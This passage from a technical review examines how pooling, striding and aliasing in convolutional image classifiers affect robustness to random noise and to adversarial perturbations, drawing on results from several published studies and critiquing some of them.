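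Suppose the $m$ values in a pooling window have independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Their average has no bias, and its error has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Their maximum has a positive bias, because it tends to pick a value that the noise has raised. For four equal activations and Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$, the average has a root-mean-square error of $0.1/\sqrt{4} = 0.05$. The largest of four independent standard Gaussian numbers has a mean of 1.03 and a mean square of 1.55, so the maximum is too high by 0.103 on average and its root-mean-square error is $0.1 \times \sqrt{1.55} = 0.125$. The table extends the example to larger windows, with the spread defined as the standard deviation of the error after subtracting the bias.

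| Window | Average: total error | Maximum: bias | Maximum: spread | Maximum: total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.050 | 0.103 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| 3×3 | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.060 | 0.160 |
| 4×4 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.054 | 0.185 |
| 6×6 | 0.017 | 0.212 | 0.048 | 0.217 |

Plain striding, which keeps one fixed value per window, has an error of 0.1 and no bias at every window size. Max pooling behaves almost the same way when one activation exceeds the others by many times $\sigma$, because it then nearly always returns that activation. Averaging is also less sensitive in the worst case within a single window, but whole networks need a separate test with adversarial perturbations.

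### Rank gains among pretrained models

The researchers compared the 1,174 models by adding strong noise to ImageNet photographs, with $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 0.44 for pixel values from 0 to 1. They ranked the models by accuracy, first without noise and then with it, and used the change in rank as their main measure of robustness. Models with larger first kernels, smaller input images or average pooling tended to rise in the ranking under noise. Vision transformers trained on labelled images rose more than those from CLIP, which learns from pairs of images and captions.

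A ViT-Base with 32-pixel patches gained the most places, 506. In the table, ImageNet-1k is the standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-21k is a much larger dataset used for pretraining. Sharpness-aware training optimizes for weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss.

| ViT-Base model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise | Points lost | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
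| 32-pixel patches, ImageNet-1k | 74.90% | 58.44% | 16.46 | 506 up |
| 16-pixel patches, ImageNet-1k | 79.15% | 62.21% | 16.94 | 375 up |
| 32-pixel patches, ImageNet-21k | 80.71% | 65.31% | 15.40 | 327 up |
| 16-pixel patches, ImageNet-21k | 84.53% | 71.19% | 13.34 | 65 up |
| 32-pixel patches, ImageNet-1k, sharpness-aware | 73.69% | 51.33% | 22.36 | 353 up |
| 16-pixel patches, CLIP | 85.94% | 70.81% | 15.13 | 74 down |

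In both the ImageNet-1k and the ImageNet-21k pair, the model with 32-pixel patches rises more places in the ranking than the other model but is less accurate under noise. In the ImageNet-1k pair, it loses half a point less accuracy than the other model. In the ImageNet-21k pair, it loses two points more but rises 262 places further. The sharpness-aware model loses more accuracy than any other model in the table but rises 353 places.

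A model's change in rank depends on where it starts and how many other models have similar scores. The model with 16-pixel patches and ImageNet-21k pretraining started in 257th place, so it could gain at most 256 places, while the one that gained 506 places started in 1,075th. Suppose 100 models score between 80% and 81% on clean images and all lose 20 points. A model that starts just below them and loses 18 points passes all 100, while a model that starts in first place at 90% and loses only 10 points gains no places.

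The researchers defend the measure with a linear approximation. If model $i$ has clean accuracy $p_i$ and loses $\rho_i$ points per unit of noise, it swaps places with model $j$ at the noise level

$$\tau^* = \frac{p_i - p_j}{\rho_i - \rho_j}.$$

The change in a model's rank is then the net number of swaps. A model that loses accuracy more slowly than its neighbours passes them, but the number it passes also depends on how many were just ahead of it. The researchers warn against reading much into the absolute size of a rank change and prefer to compare two models' changes. The ImageNet-21k pair shows that this comparison can also mislead. They recommend the version with 32-pixel patches as an example of a noise-resistant design, although the version with 16-pixel patches was 5.9 points more accurate under the same noise.

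That pair is also relevant to whether discarding information protects a model. With 32-pixel patches, the patch embedding discards three quarters of the input dimensions, so on average three quarters of the noise's squared length has no effect. The model still lost more accuracy to noise than the one with 16-pixel patches, which discards almost nothing at this step. Perhaps the discarded detail would have helped the classifier more than the discarded noise would have hurt it. But the model with 32-pixel patches also has a quarter as many tokens, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

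The finding about input size is better supported. The paper lists nine ViT-Base models in versions for both 224-pixel and 384-pixel images. In eight of the nine, the 384-pixel version lost more points of accuracy to noise, and in six it was also less accurate under noise, despite being more accurate on clean images.

Preprocessing can distort comparisons between models. Before an image enters the network, software subtracts a mean from each colour channel and divides by a standard deviation. Many supervised vision transformers divide by 0.5 and CLIP by about 0.26, so the same pixel noise is up to 1.91 times as large when it reaches CLIP's first layer. The researchers offer this as the reason for CLIP's weakness. But the division magnifies the image's contrast by the same factor, so it doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, and a network could undo it with smaller first-layer weights. The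 choice of constants can still matter when fine-tuning existing weights. For one CLIP model fine-tuned on pet photographs, switching to the supervised models' constants raised accuracy under noise from 76.3% to 87.2%. The same switch added less than one percentage point for a supervised model pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

### Changing only the pooling layer

Pretrained models differ in many ways at once, so the researchers also trained ResNets from scratch and changed the pooling after the first convolution. They used five datasets, ran each configuration five times and added noise only at test time, with $\sigma$ between 0.1 and 0.22. With a ResNet-50, the benefit of average pooling ranged from large to negligible. On photographs of aircraft, accuracy under noise was 43.1% with average pooling and 27.3% with max pooling. On photographs of birds, the accuracies were 26.8% and 26.1%.

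The next table shows test accuracy under noise for ResNet-50-D, a variant that replaces the single 7×7 convolution with three small ones. The first three columns of results are for networks that differ only in the pooling after these convolutions, and the last is for a related network that uses average pooling in all its downsampling layers.

| Dataset | One fixed value per window | Max pooling | Average pooling | Average pooling throughout |
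|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 45.2% | 47.8% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-101) | 58.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% | 60.8% |
| Aircraft | 26.9% | 31.5% | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Birds | 27.4% | 26.0% | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| Cars | 51.6% | 54.8% | 55.3% | 58.9% |

On clean images, the first three versions were within 1.6 points of each other on every dataset, so differences in clean accuracy don't explain the differences under noise. Under noise, average pooling had the highest accuracy of the three on all five datasets. Its lead over max pooling ranged from 13.3 points on aircraft to half a point on cars, which is smaller than the variation between training runs. On birds, the lead was 5.1 points here and 0.7 in the ordinary ResNet-50. The formulas for a single window thus predict which pooling method will do better, but not by how much.

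They also fail to predict the order of the other two. For equal activations, the maximum has a larger total error than one fixed value, yet max pooling did better on four of the five datasets, possibly because most of the maximum's error is bias. In a flat region, the bias raises all the outputs by about the same amount, and a later kernel whose weights add up to zero cancels this offset. Only the spread remains, which for a 3×3 window in the example above is 0.060, compared with 0.1 for a fixed value.

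The researchers conclude that the pooling after the first convolutions accounts for most of the gain in robustness. This fits the results for pets, Caltech-101, aircraft and birds. On cars, however, changing that layer added only half a point, and using average pooling throughout the network added another 3.6 points.

### Comparing noise with smooth deformations

Accuracy under noise measures whether the predicted class stays correct, but not how much the network's output changes. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured that change and compared it with the change caused by smooth deformations. A smooth deformation, or diffeomorphism, moves each pixel by a slightly different amount without tearing or folding the picture. It barely changes an object's shape, so the object's class should stay the same.

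To generate such deformations, they add up sine waves with random strengths. At a point with coordinates $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, the horizontal displacement is

$$\tau_u(u,v) = \sum_{i^2 + j^2 \leq c^2} C_{ij} \sin(i\pi u)\sin(j\pi v),$$

where the $C_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with variance $T/(i^2+j^2)$. The vertical displacement has the same form with its own random numbers. $T$ sets the size of the deformation and $c$ the finest wave it may contain. All the sines are zero at the edges of the image, so the frame stays fixed and no content leaves the picture, unlike in a crop shift. Petrini and colleagues chose displacements of about one pixel, because with smaller ones the result depended on the method of interpolation.

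For a network $f$, a deformation $\tau$, noise $\eta$ and two different test images $x$ and $z$, they define

$$D = \frac{\langle\|f(\tau x) - f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x) - f(z)\|^2\rangle}, \qquad G = \frac{\langle\|f(x + \eta) - f(x)\|^2\rangle}{\langle\|f(x) - f(z)\|^2\rangle}, \qquad R = \frac{D}{G}.$$

The brackets stand for a mean or median over images and random changes. $D$ measures sensitivity to deformations and $G$ sensitivity to noise, both relative to the difference between two unrelated images. The noise has the same length as the average pixel change that the deformations cause. If $R = 1$, a deformation moves the output as much as random noise of equal size.

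Before training, $R$ was close to 1. Training reduced it to mostly between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks but increased it in a fully connected network. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the test error was about $0.2\sqrt{R}$, or 2% for $R = 0.01$ and 6% for $R = 0.1$. The correlation between the logarithms of $R$ and the test error was 0.97.

A network can have a low $R$ without ignoring deformations, since $R$ also falls when sensitivity to noise rises. Petrini and colleagues found that in ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, $G$ rose with the number of training images on all three datasets they tried, while $D$ rose in some cases and fell in others. Architectures with lower test error also tended to be more sensitive to noise. Tomasini and colleagues found the same pattern after adding noise to the CIFAR-10 training images, so clean training images don't seem to explain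 it.

Petrini and colleagues suggest that accurate classifiers need outputs that change steeply in some directions. Two training images of different classes may be far apart in directions irrelevant to the class and close together in the one that matters. A network that ignores the irrelevant directions can fit both labels only if its output changes steeply along the relevant one, which also makes noise move the output further. On this account, a high $G$ is partly a by-product of learning the right distinction. $G$ is not an error rate, because noise can move an output a good deal without changing the predicted class. The correlation between $R$ and accuracy also doesn't establish that a lower $R$ improves accuracy.

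### How pooling can raise sensitivity to noise

Tomasini and colleagues looked for the mechanism inside the networks. A convolution kernel with equal weights performs average pooling, up to a scale factor, so a network can learn to pool even if its designer included no pooling layers. In a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, the weights within each kernel became more nearly equal in layers 2 to 6 during training. They also shuffled the connections between channels at random but left each kernel intact. This destroys any pooling across channels, in which a network combines kernels that detect, for example, rotated versions of one pattern. $R$ still fell from layer to layer, but less than without the shuffling, so trained networks pool both over positions and across channels.

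To isolate pooling over positions, they trained networks on images that are empty except for two bright pixels. In one task, the class depends on whether the pixels are closer together than a set distance, and in another, on whether they fall in the same patch of a fixed grid. The exact position of each pixel is mostly irrelevant, and the trained networks did pool over positions. On the first task, the more accurate architectures were again less sensitive to deformations and more sensitive to noise.

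These tasks are simple enough that we can calculate both sensitivities. Take a row of $L$ positions and layers whose kernel size equals their stride, so that each value in a deep layer is a sum over $A$ input positions. If a bright pixel moves by one position, the layer's output changes only when the pixel crosses from one window into the next. That happens about once in $A$ moves, so $D$ is proportional to $1/A$. Without strides, repeated averaging spreads each bright pixel into a smooth bump about $A$ positions wide. Moving the pixel by one position then changes the output slightly every time, which makes $D$ proportional to $1/A^2$. At $A = 32$, $D$ is 1/32 with strides and 1/1,024 without, apart from constant factors. Strides therefore leave a network more sensitive to small movements at the same $A$.

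The calculation for noise depends on ReLU. Without it, the sum of $A$ independent noise values grows only as $\sqrt{A}$, because positive and negative values partly cancel. Its square grows as $A$, and there are $L/A$ outputs, so the total stays constant. ReLU removes the negative values in the empty parts of the image. The remaining values are positive and no longer cancel, so each sum grows as $A$ and its square as $A^2$. With $L/A$ outputs, $G$ is then proportional to $A$. Tomasini and colleagues derive the same growth for networks without strides.

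Measurements on networks trained for the two tasks followed these predictions. For the network without strides, however, the researchers inserted noise that had already passed through a ReLU, because ordinary noise did not yet show the predicted growth with $A$. That experiment confirms that rectified noise accumulates, but it does not test whether the network rectifies the noise in the first place. The explanation remains a hypothesis for photographs, because the researchers did not train otherwise identical networks without ReLU on photographs.

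After ReLU, Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ has a mean of $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40\sigma$ and a variance of about $0.34\sigma^2$. Averaging $m$ such values divides the variance by $m$ but does not change the mean, so with $\sigma = 0.1$, no amount of averaging brings the typical error below 0.040. Averaging also shrinks a small signal, which makes the error larger relative to it. Suppose one of 64 positions has an activation of 1 and the rest are zero. The table gives the summed squared error from noise across all outputs, divided by the squared size of the signal. It ignores the small difference that noise makes at the active position.

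| Values per window | Number of outputs | Noise relative to signal, no ReLU | Noise relative to signal, after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.85 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.64 | 6.74 |

ReLU at first halves the noise because it removes the negative values. As the windows grow, the positive mean of ReLU's output dominates, and with 64 values per window the ratio is ten times what it would be without ReLU.

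The formulas in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* describe the opposite case, in which all activations in a window are equal. If they are also well above zero, ReLU leaves their noise unchanged, and averaging reduces the noise without diluting the signal. Average pooling can beat max pooling even where the activations are zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 2×2 window, rectified noise raises the average by 0.040 and the maximum by about 0.105. Replacing max pooling with average pooling can therefore make a network more robust, but pooling over larger regions can make it more sensitive to noise relative to a sparse signal.

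In a trained model, one can measure the two kinds of error separately at any layer. Run the same image through the network with many independent draws of noise, and let $\bar{f}$ be the average of the layer's outputs. The mean squared change then splits into two parts:

$$\langle\|f(x+\eta) - f(x)\|^2\rangle = \|\bar{f} - f(x)\|^2 + \langle\|f(x+\eta) - \bar{f}\|^2\rangle.$$

The first part is the offset that ReLU and max pooling can create, and more averaging over positions won't remove it. The second is random variation, which averaging or an anti-aliasing filter can reduce. If the offset increases sharply at a max-pooling layer, average pooling is worth trying there.

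## Testing a model with adversarial perturbations and measuring aliasing

An adversarial test searches for the small change to an image that does the most damage to the prediction. In theory, unlike striding, average pooling limits this damage. In experiments, averaging helps, but less than the theory predicts. Networks trained to withstand adversarial perturbations show less aliasing in their downsampling layers, but it's unclear whether this contributes to their robustness.

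### How far a small perturbation can raise the loss

Let $L$ be the loss of a classifier on an image $x$ with its correct label, and let $g = \nabla_x L$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + g \cdot \delta.$$

The attacker wants the largest possible $g \cdot \delta$. If each pixel value may change by at most $\epsilon$, the best choice is the gradient-sign change of Goodfellow and colleagues, which raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. If the Euclidean length of $\delta$ is limited to $\epsilon$ instead, the best choice is to move along $g$, which raises the loss by $\epsilon \sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. For $g = (0.3, -0.1, 0.2)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.06 under the first limit and by 0.037 under the second.

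Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) state the general rule in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*: if the $p$-norm of $\delta$ is limited to $\epsilon$, an attack raises the loss by $\epsilon \|g\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The rule is exact only for infinitesimal perturbations, so they tested it on convolutional networks with the same architecture, trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel value to change by 0.5% of its range, just over one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The share of images whose predicted class an attack could change depended almost entirely on the average gradient norm, regardless of the training method.

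The same approximation explains what adversarial training does. If clean and perturbed images have equal weight in the training loss, then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[L(x) + L(x + \delta)\right] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q.$$

To first order, adversarial training is ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient determines how much a small perturbation can increase the loss. Adversarial training penalizes it directly, whereas changing the pooling layer can only affect it indirectly.

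The loss gradient has a weakness as a measure for comparing models. Multiplying all of a model's class scores by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the loss and its gradient. A measure without this problem follows from applying the approximation to the scores themselves. If $f_c$ is the score of the predicted class and $f_j$ that of a rival, the smallest perturbation that swaps them has a size of roughly

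$$\epsilon_j \approx \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x (f_c - f_j)(x)\|_q}.$$

The smallest $\epsilon_j$ over all other classes estimates how far the image is from the nearest point where the prediction changes. Scaling the scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the estimate doesn't change.

### Why striding gives no protection and averaging gives some

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate the size of the gradient in a network with random starting weights. The standard scheme gives each weight a mean of zero and a variance of $2/m$, where $m$ is the number of inputs to the neuron. The derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel value is a sum over all paths through the network from that pixel to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU along it is inactive. When we square this sum and take the expected value,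 the products of different paths cancel on average, leaving the squares. Each neuron on a path contributes the variance $2/m$ times the probability ½ that its ReLU is active, which equals $1/m$. This gives

$$E\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right] = \sum_{\text{paths from } x_i}\ \prod_{\text{neurons}} \frac{1}{m}.$$

We can evaluate the sum with a random walk that starts at the class score and moves backwards, choosing one of the $m$ inputs at each neuron with equal probability. The product is then the probability of one path. Every walk ends at some input, so the probabilities add to 1 over all $d$ inputs. The sum of the squared derivatives therefore has the same expected value for any depth, kernel size or stride.

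If the derivatives are spread evenly, each is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. An attacker who changes each of the $d$ values by $\epsilon$ can then move the score by about $\epsilon \cdot d \cdot 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. In practice, weights are smaller when a neuron has more inputs. If they stayed the same size, the effect would be proportional to $d$, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, which this estimate corrects.

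A stride removes some of the paths, but every walk still ends at an input, so the sum of the squared derivatives doesn't fall. Suppose the first layer skips three quarters of the pixels. The skipped pixels have zero derivatives, and the squared derivatives of the rest are four times as large. If the attacker's limit is on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the attacker can do as much damage as before. If the limit is on the change to each pixel, the damage falls by half, to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}/2$, because only a quarter of the pixels have any effect and each has twice the derivative. The theorem for per-pixel limits excludes this case by requiring that all inputs have equivalent paths to the output. Ordinary strided convolutions with larger kernels roughly satisfy this requirement.

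Average pooling escapes the argument because its weights aren't random. A window of $a$ values gives each a fixed weight of $1/a$, with a square of $1/a^2$, whereas the random walk assigns each input a factor of $1/a$. Every path through the pooling layer therefore loses an additional factor of $a$. With $n$ such layers, averaging over $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ values in windows that don't overlap, the theorem gives

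$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{a_1 a_2 \cdots a_n}}.$$

Each 2×2 average thus halves the gradient. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the same factor for a single layer without assuming random weights. Average pooling over $k \times k$ windows passes on at most $1/k$ of a perturbation's length, while max pooling can pass on all of it.

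Average pooling reduces the lengths of a smooth perturbation and a smooth feature map to $1/k$, so the perturbation stays as large relative to the signal. Later layers can restore the signal with larger weights, but this restores the perturbation too. Average pooling gives more lasting protection against fine perturbations, because averaging cancels them and keeps the smooth signal.

To test the theorem, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. They placed a downsampling step after every second convolution and used plain striding, max pooling or average pooling over 2×2 windows. They trained 20 networks of each kind. With three downsampling steps, the theorem predicts that the gradient at the start of training is $2^3 = 8$ times smaller for average pooling than for striding.

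All three kinds of network reached similar accuracy on clean images, and those with average pooling were the most robust to adversarial perturbations. But they were more vulnerable than the theorem implied. During training, their gradients grew to about ten times their starting size, which did not happen in the strided networks. This growth is enough to cancel much of an eightfold advantage. The researchers couldn't explain it, though larger weights in later layers could have caused it. They also suggest that a network that downsamples to a single position using only average pooling would be completely robust at the start of training. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that the damage would no longer grow with image size.

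The dependence on image size seems to favour shrinking images before classifying them. To isolate the effect of size, the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to up to 256×256 pixels by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. Networks trained on the larger images were about as accurate on clean images, but their gradient norms grew with $\sqrt{d}$ and they became more vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Sufficiently strong adversarial training removed this growth.

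The next experiment used about 80,000 real photographs at 256×256 pixels, sorted into 12 classes. Adversarially trained networks achieved much better combinations of accuracy and robustness when they received the original photographs than when they received shrunken copies. Reducing the resolution limits what an attacker can do, but it also discards information that a well-trained network can use.

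### Tracing the damage through the layers

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, tried to determine which layers turn a small perturbation into a wrong prediction. For each layer, they trained a generator that converts the layer's output back into a natural-looking image, keeping the features that matter for classification. They ran perturbed digits through the network up to layer $i$, converted the output into an image and gave that image to the same classifier. If $\text{Acc}_i$ is the classifier's accuracy on these images, the vulnerability of layer $i$ is the drop from the layer before:

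$$\text{Vul}_i = \text{Acc}_{i-1} - \text{Acc}_i, \qquad \text{Acc}_0 = 1.$$

The perturbations came from projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the sign of the gradient and keeps the total change within a set limit. The attack took 40 steps and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for one architecture after ordinary training and after adversarial training.

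| Layer | Contains max pooling | Accuracy, ordinary | Drop, ordinary | Drop, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | No | 52.6% | 47.4 | 4.9 |
| Convolution 2 | Yes | 26.3% | 26.3 | 1.1 |
| Convolution 3 | No | 21.6% | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Convolution 4 | Yes | 9.9% | 11.7 | 1.3 |
| Fully connected 1 | No | 4.3% | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Fully connected 2 | No | 3.0% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Fully connected 3 | No | 3.5% | −0.5 | 0.5 |

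In the ordinary network, the two layers with max pooling account for 38 percentage points of lost accuracy. The perturbations changed which position held the maximum in 40.9% of the windows in the first pooling layer and 18.1% in the second. Zheng and colleagues conclude that layers tend to be more vulnerable when they lose more information.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The largest drop occurs in the first convolution, which doesn't pool. The paper attributes this drop to a change in the data's format that supposedly loses information, but it doesn't measure information loss in any layer. The method also treats each pooling layer and its convolution as one unit, so it can't separate their effects. Finally, the generator may cause part of the drop, because a generator trained on natural images may turn a slightly distorted feature map into the wrong digit.

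Their follow-up experiment is a better test of pooling. They replaced max pooling with average pooling and retrained the networks adversarially.

| Network and dataset | Attack | Max pooling | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | One step | 95.62% | 95.72% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | PGD, 40 steps | 89.33% | 91.56% |
| Small network, handwritten digits | PGD, 100 steps | 81.98% | 87.48% |
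| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 46.97% | 48.25% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 45.69% | 47.09% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 53.08% | 54.68% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD, 100 steps | 51.65% | 52.59% |

Average pooling was more robust in every comparison, as it mostly was under random noise in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*. On CIFAR-10, the gains are only 0.9 to 1.6 points, too small to rely on without several training runs. On the digits, the gain depends heavily on the attack. The two kinds of pooling are practically equal against a single-step attack, but average pooling is 5.5 points better against a 100-step attack.

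### A measure of aliasing

The folding formula suggests a way to measure aliasing directly: compare the output of a strided layer with what the same layer would output if no frequencies folded. Grabinski (2025), in *Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules*, uses such a measure to study adversarially trained networks. For each strided convolution, the calculation has four steps:

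1. Run the layer normally, with stride 2, and compute the Fourier transform $F^{\text{strided}}$ of its output.
2. Run the same convolution with stride 1 and compute the Fourier transform of that larger output.
3. Remove all frequencies too high for the sparser grid. The remaining low frequencies form $F^{\text{free}}$, an alias-free transform of the same size as $F^{\text{strided}}$.
4. Add up the absolute differences between the two transforms and average the sums over the $K$ feature maps:

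$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left\|F^{\text{free}}_k - F^{\text{strided}}_k\right\|_1.$$

Each transform is divided by its number of positions, so a wave has the same strength on both grids. The measure is zero if no frequency folds onto another.

For example, the row of eight values $\cos(\pi n/4) + 0.5\cos(3\pi n/4)$ combines the two waves that looked alike after subsampling, with the fine one at half strength. A stride of 2 outputs 1.5, 0, −1.5, 0. Without the fine wave, the output would be the alias-free 1, 0, −1, 0. Each output is a single wave, which the Fourier transform splits equally between a positive and a negative frequency. The coefficient at each frequency is 0.75 for the strided output and 0.5 for the alias-free output, so AM is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

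If the row moves by one pixel, the fine wave opposes the coarse one and the strength of the output falls from 1.5 to 0.5, but AM is still 0.5. AM therefore measures the amount of aliasing, whether it strengthens or weakens the true signal in a particular image.

AM also depends on the scale of the feature map. Doubling all the values in a feature map and halving the next layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but doubles AM. A difference in AM between two networks can therefore partly reflect the size of their activations. *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) avoids this problem by using the aliasing ratio, which is the power in the frequencies above the limit divided by the total power. In the example it is $0.5^2/(1 + 0.5^2) = 0.2$, and doubling the row doesn't change it. For a trained model, it makes sense to report both measures.

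Neither number measures lost information, since both treat each channel separately and aliased channels can together preserve a signal.

### Aliasing and adversarial training

Grabinski applied the measure to CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, a public collection of adversarially trained models. The networks were wide 28-layer ResNets with four downsampling operations and 18-layer ResNets with six. She compared the aliasing in each operation with the network's accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks. The networks without adversarial training classified no images correctly under attack, and they generally had much more aliasing than the adversarially trained ones. In the 18-layer networks, this difference was mainly in the earlier downsampling layers, with no clear difference in the last ones.

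Across the wide ResNets, accuracy under attack was negatively correlated with aliasing in every downsampling operation. But only two of these networks had ordinary training, and they were far from the adversarially trained group. A correlation across two separate groups mostly shows that the groups differ, and is weaker evidence that aliasing predicts robustness among networks trained in the same way. The two ordinary networks also differed from each other in aliasing, although both had zero accuracy under attack.

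A second kind of evidence comes from measuring aliasing during training. One form of adversarial training needs little compute because it uses only the single-step gradient-sign change, known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). After many epochs (passes through the training data), a network trained this way can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting single-step ones, which is called catastrophic overfitting. This happened after around 70 epochs in a wide ResNet and around 180 in an 18-layer ResNet. As accuracy under PGD fell to zero in both networks, aliasing rose sharply and stayed high.

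This coincidence is the basis for a rule on when to stop training:

1. After each epoch, measure the aliasing in the second layer on 100 training images, averaging the values for the main path and the shortcut.
2. Compare the new value with the running median of earlier values, which smooths out differences between batches of images.
3. Stop if the new value exceeds the median by more than 33%.

In five training runs of the 18-layer network, thresholds between 30% and 35% selected the same epoch as a direct test with PGD. The measurement took about 0.9 seconds per epoch, a modest saving over the 1.3 seconds for the PGD test. The 33% threshold came from these same runs, so another architecture or dataset may need a different one. The rule also detects the collapse only as it happens.

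Adversarial training may reduce aliasing only as a side effect. It penalizes large responses to small input changes, and many of the changes that fool an ordinary network are fine patterns. A network can reduce this penalty by responding less to fine detail in general. Its feature maps then contain fewer high frequencies, so downsampling causes less aliasing, even if aliasing did not contribute to the original vulnerability. The same explanation fits catastrophic overfitting, since a network that becomes sensitive to fine patterns again will also have more high frequencies that can alias.

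Perturbations against robust networks consisted mainly of low frequencies, but after catastrophic overfitting they shifted towards high ones. Aliasing could have caused this shift by making the networks vulnerable to fine perturbations, but the networks could also simply have responded more strongly to fine detail. Grabinski later designed downsampling layers without aliasing, FLC pooling and ASAP, which allow more direct tests of aliasing's role.

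### Reducing aliasing on purpose

Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022), in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, start with a constructed attack that depends on aliasing. Their example is an edge detector with stride 2 applied to an image. In one dimension, take the kernel (−1, 1) and a smooth hidden pattern $t[n]$, and add $\epsilon(-1)^n t[n]$ to the row. The added values flicker from one pixel to the next and are hard to see. At each even position the kernel outputs

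$$-\epsilon t[n+1] - \epsilon t[n] \approx -2\epsilon t[n].$$

At the odd positions it outputs about $+2\epsilon t[n]$. Without a stride, the signs would alternate, and a later layer that averages neighbours would remove the pattern. With stride 2, only the negative values remain, and the hidden pattern appears as a smooth image at twice its original strength. The kernel amplifies the pattern, and the stride turns it into a signal that later layers can't separate from a real feature. Aliasing can therefore carry an adversarial perturbation, though this example doesn't show how often perturbations found by search work this way.

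To find out, they reduced aliasing in VGG11 and ResNet-50 networks. They blurred feature maps before each stride and before and after each max-pooling layer. Since the ReLU creates new high frequencies by cutting off negative values, they also enlarged the feature map before the ReLU and blurred it, and they shifted each channel so that the ReLU set at most 40% of its values to zero. The table shows the accuracy of the ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10. Each pixel value could change by at most $\epsilon$, in units of 1/255 of the pixel range, and PGD took 20 steps.

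| Model | Clean | PGD, $\epsilon=2$ | PGD, $\epsilon=4$ | PGD, $\epsilon=8$ | FGSM, $\epsilon=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% | 26.83% |
| Blurred input only | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% | 27.19% |
| Anti-aliased throughout | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% | 39.81% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% | 51.29% |
| Both, with two of five blocks anti-aliased | 82.95% | 74.20% | 62.63% | 39.50% | 53.26% |

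At $\epsilon = 2$, anti-aliasing without adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 50 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6 points. At $\epsilon = 8$, most of the benefit was gone. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64×64 photographs, the gain was smaller and the loss on clean images was larger. Anti-aliasing cut the ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 66.61% to 48.53% and raised its accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon = 2$ from 4.04% to 21.83%. Adversarial training was more accurate in both cases, reaching 55.57% on clean images and 45.41% under the same attack.

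Combining the two methods helped mainly against attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which the adversarial training hadn't covered. At the largest Euclidean limit, accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.28% with adversarial training alone to 38.29% with both methods. With a per-pixel limit of $\epsilon = 8$, the combination was 1.0 to 3.3 points less accurate than adversarial training alone in all four pairings of network and dataset.

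Changing only the first two or three of the five blocks gave most of the available robustness in nearly every case. This agrees with the finding that adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones mainly in the aliasing of their earlier layers.

This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba changed the aliasing directly and kept the training method the same. But their changes did more than reduce aliasing, since a blur weakens fine perturbations whether or not a stride follows it. On CIFAR-10, blurring only the input raised accuracy at $\epsilon = 2$ from 11.73% to 29.66%, although it left every downsampling layer unchanged. In ResNet-50, blurring without the shifted ReLU was much less effective than the two together, so a good part of the gain depended on a change outside the downsampling layers. The results show that these changes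 together make networks more robust to small perturbations, but they don't show how much of the gain came from reducing aliasing.

### Can an aliasing measure predict robustness?

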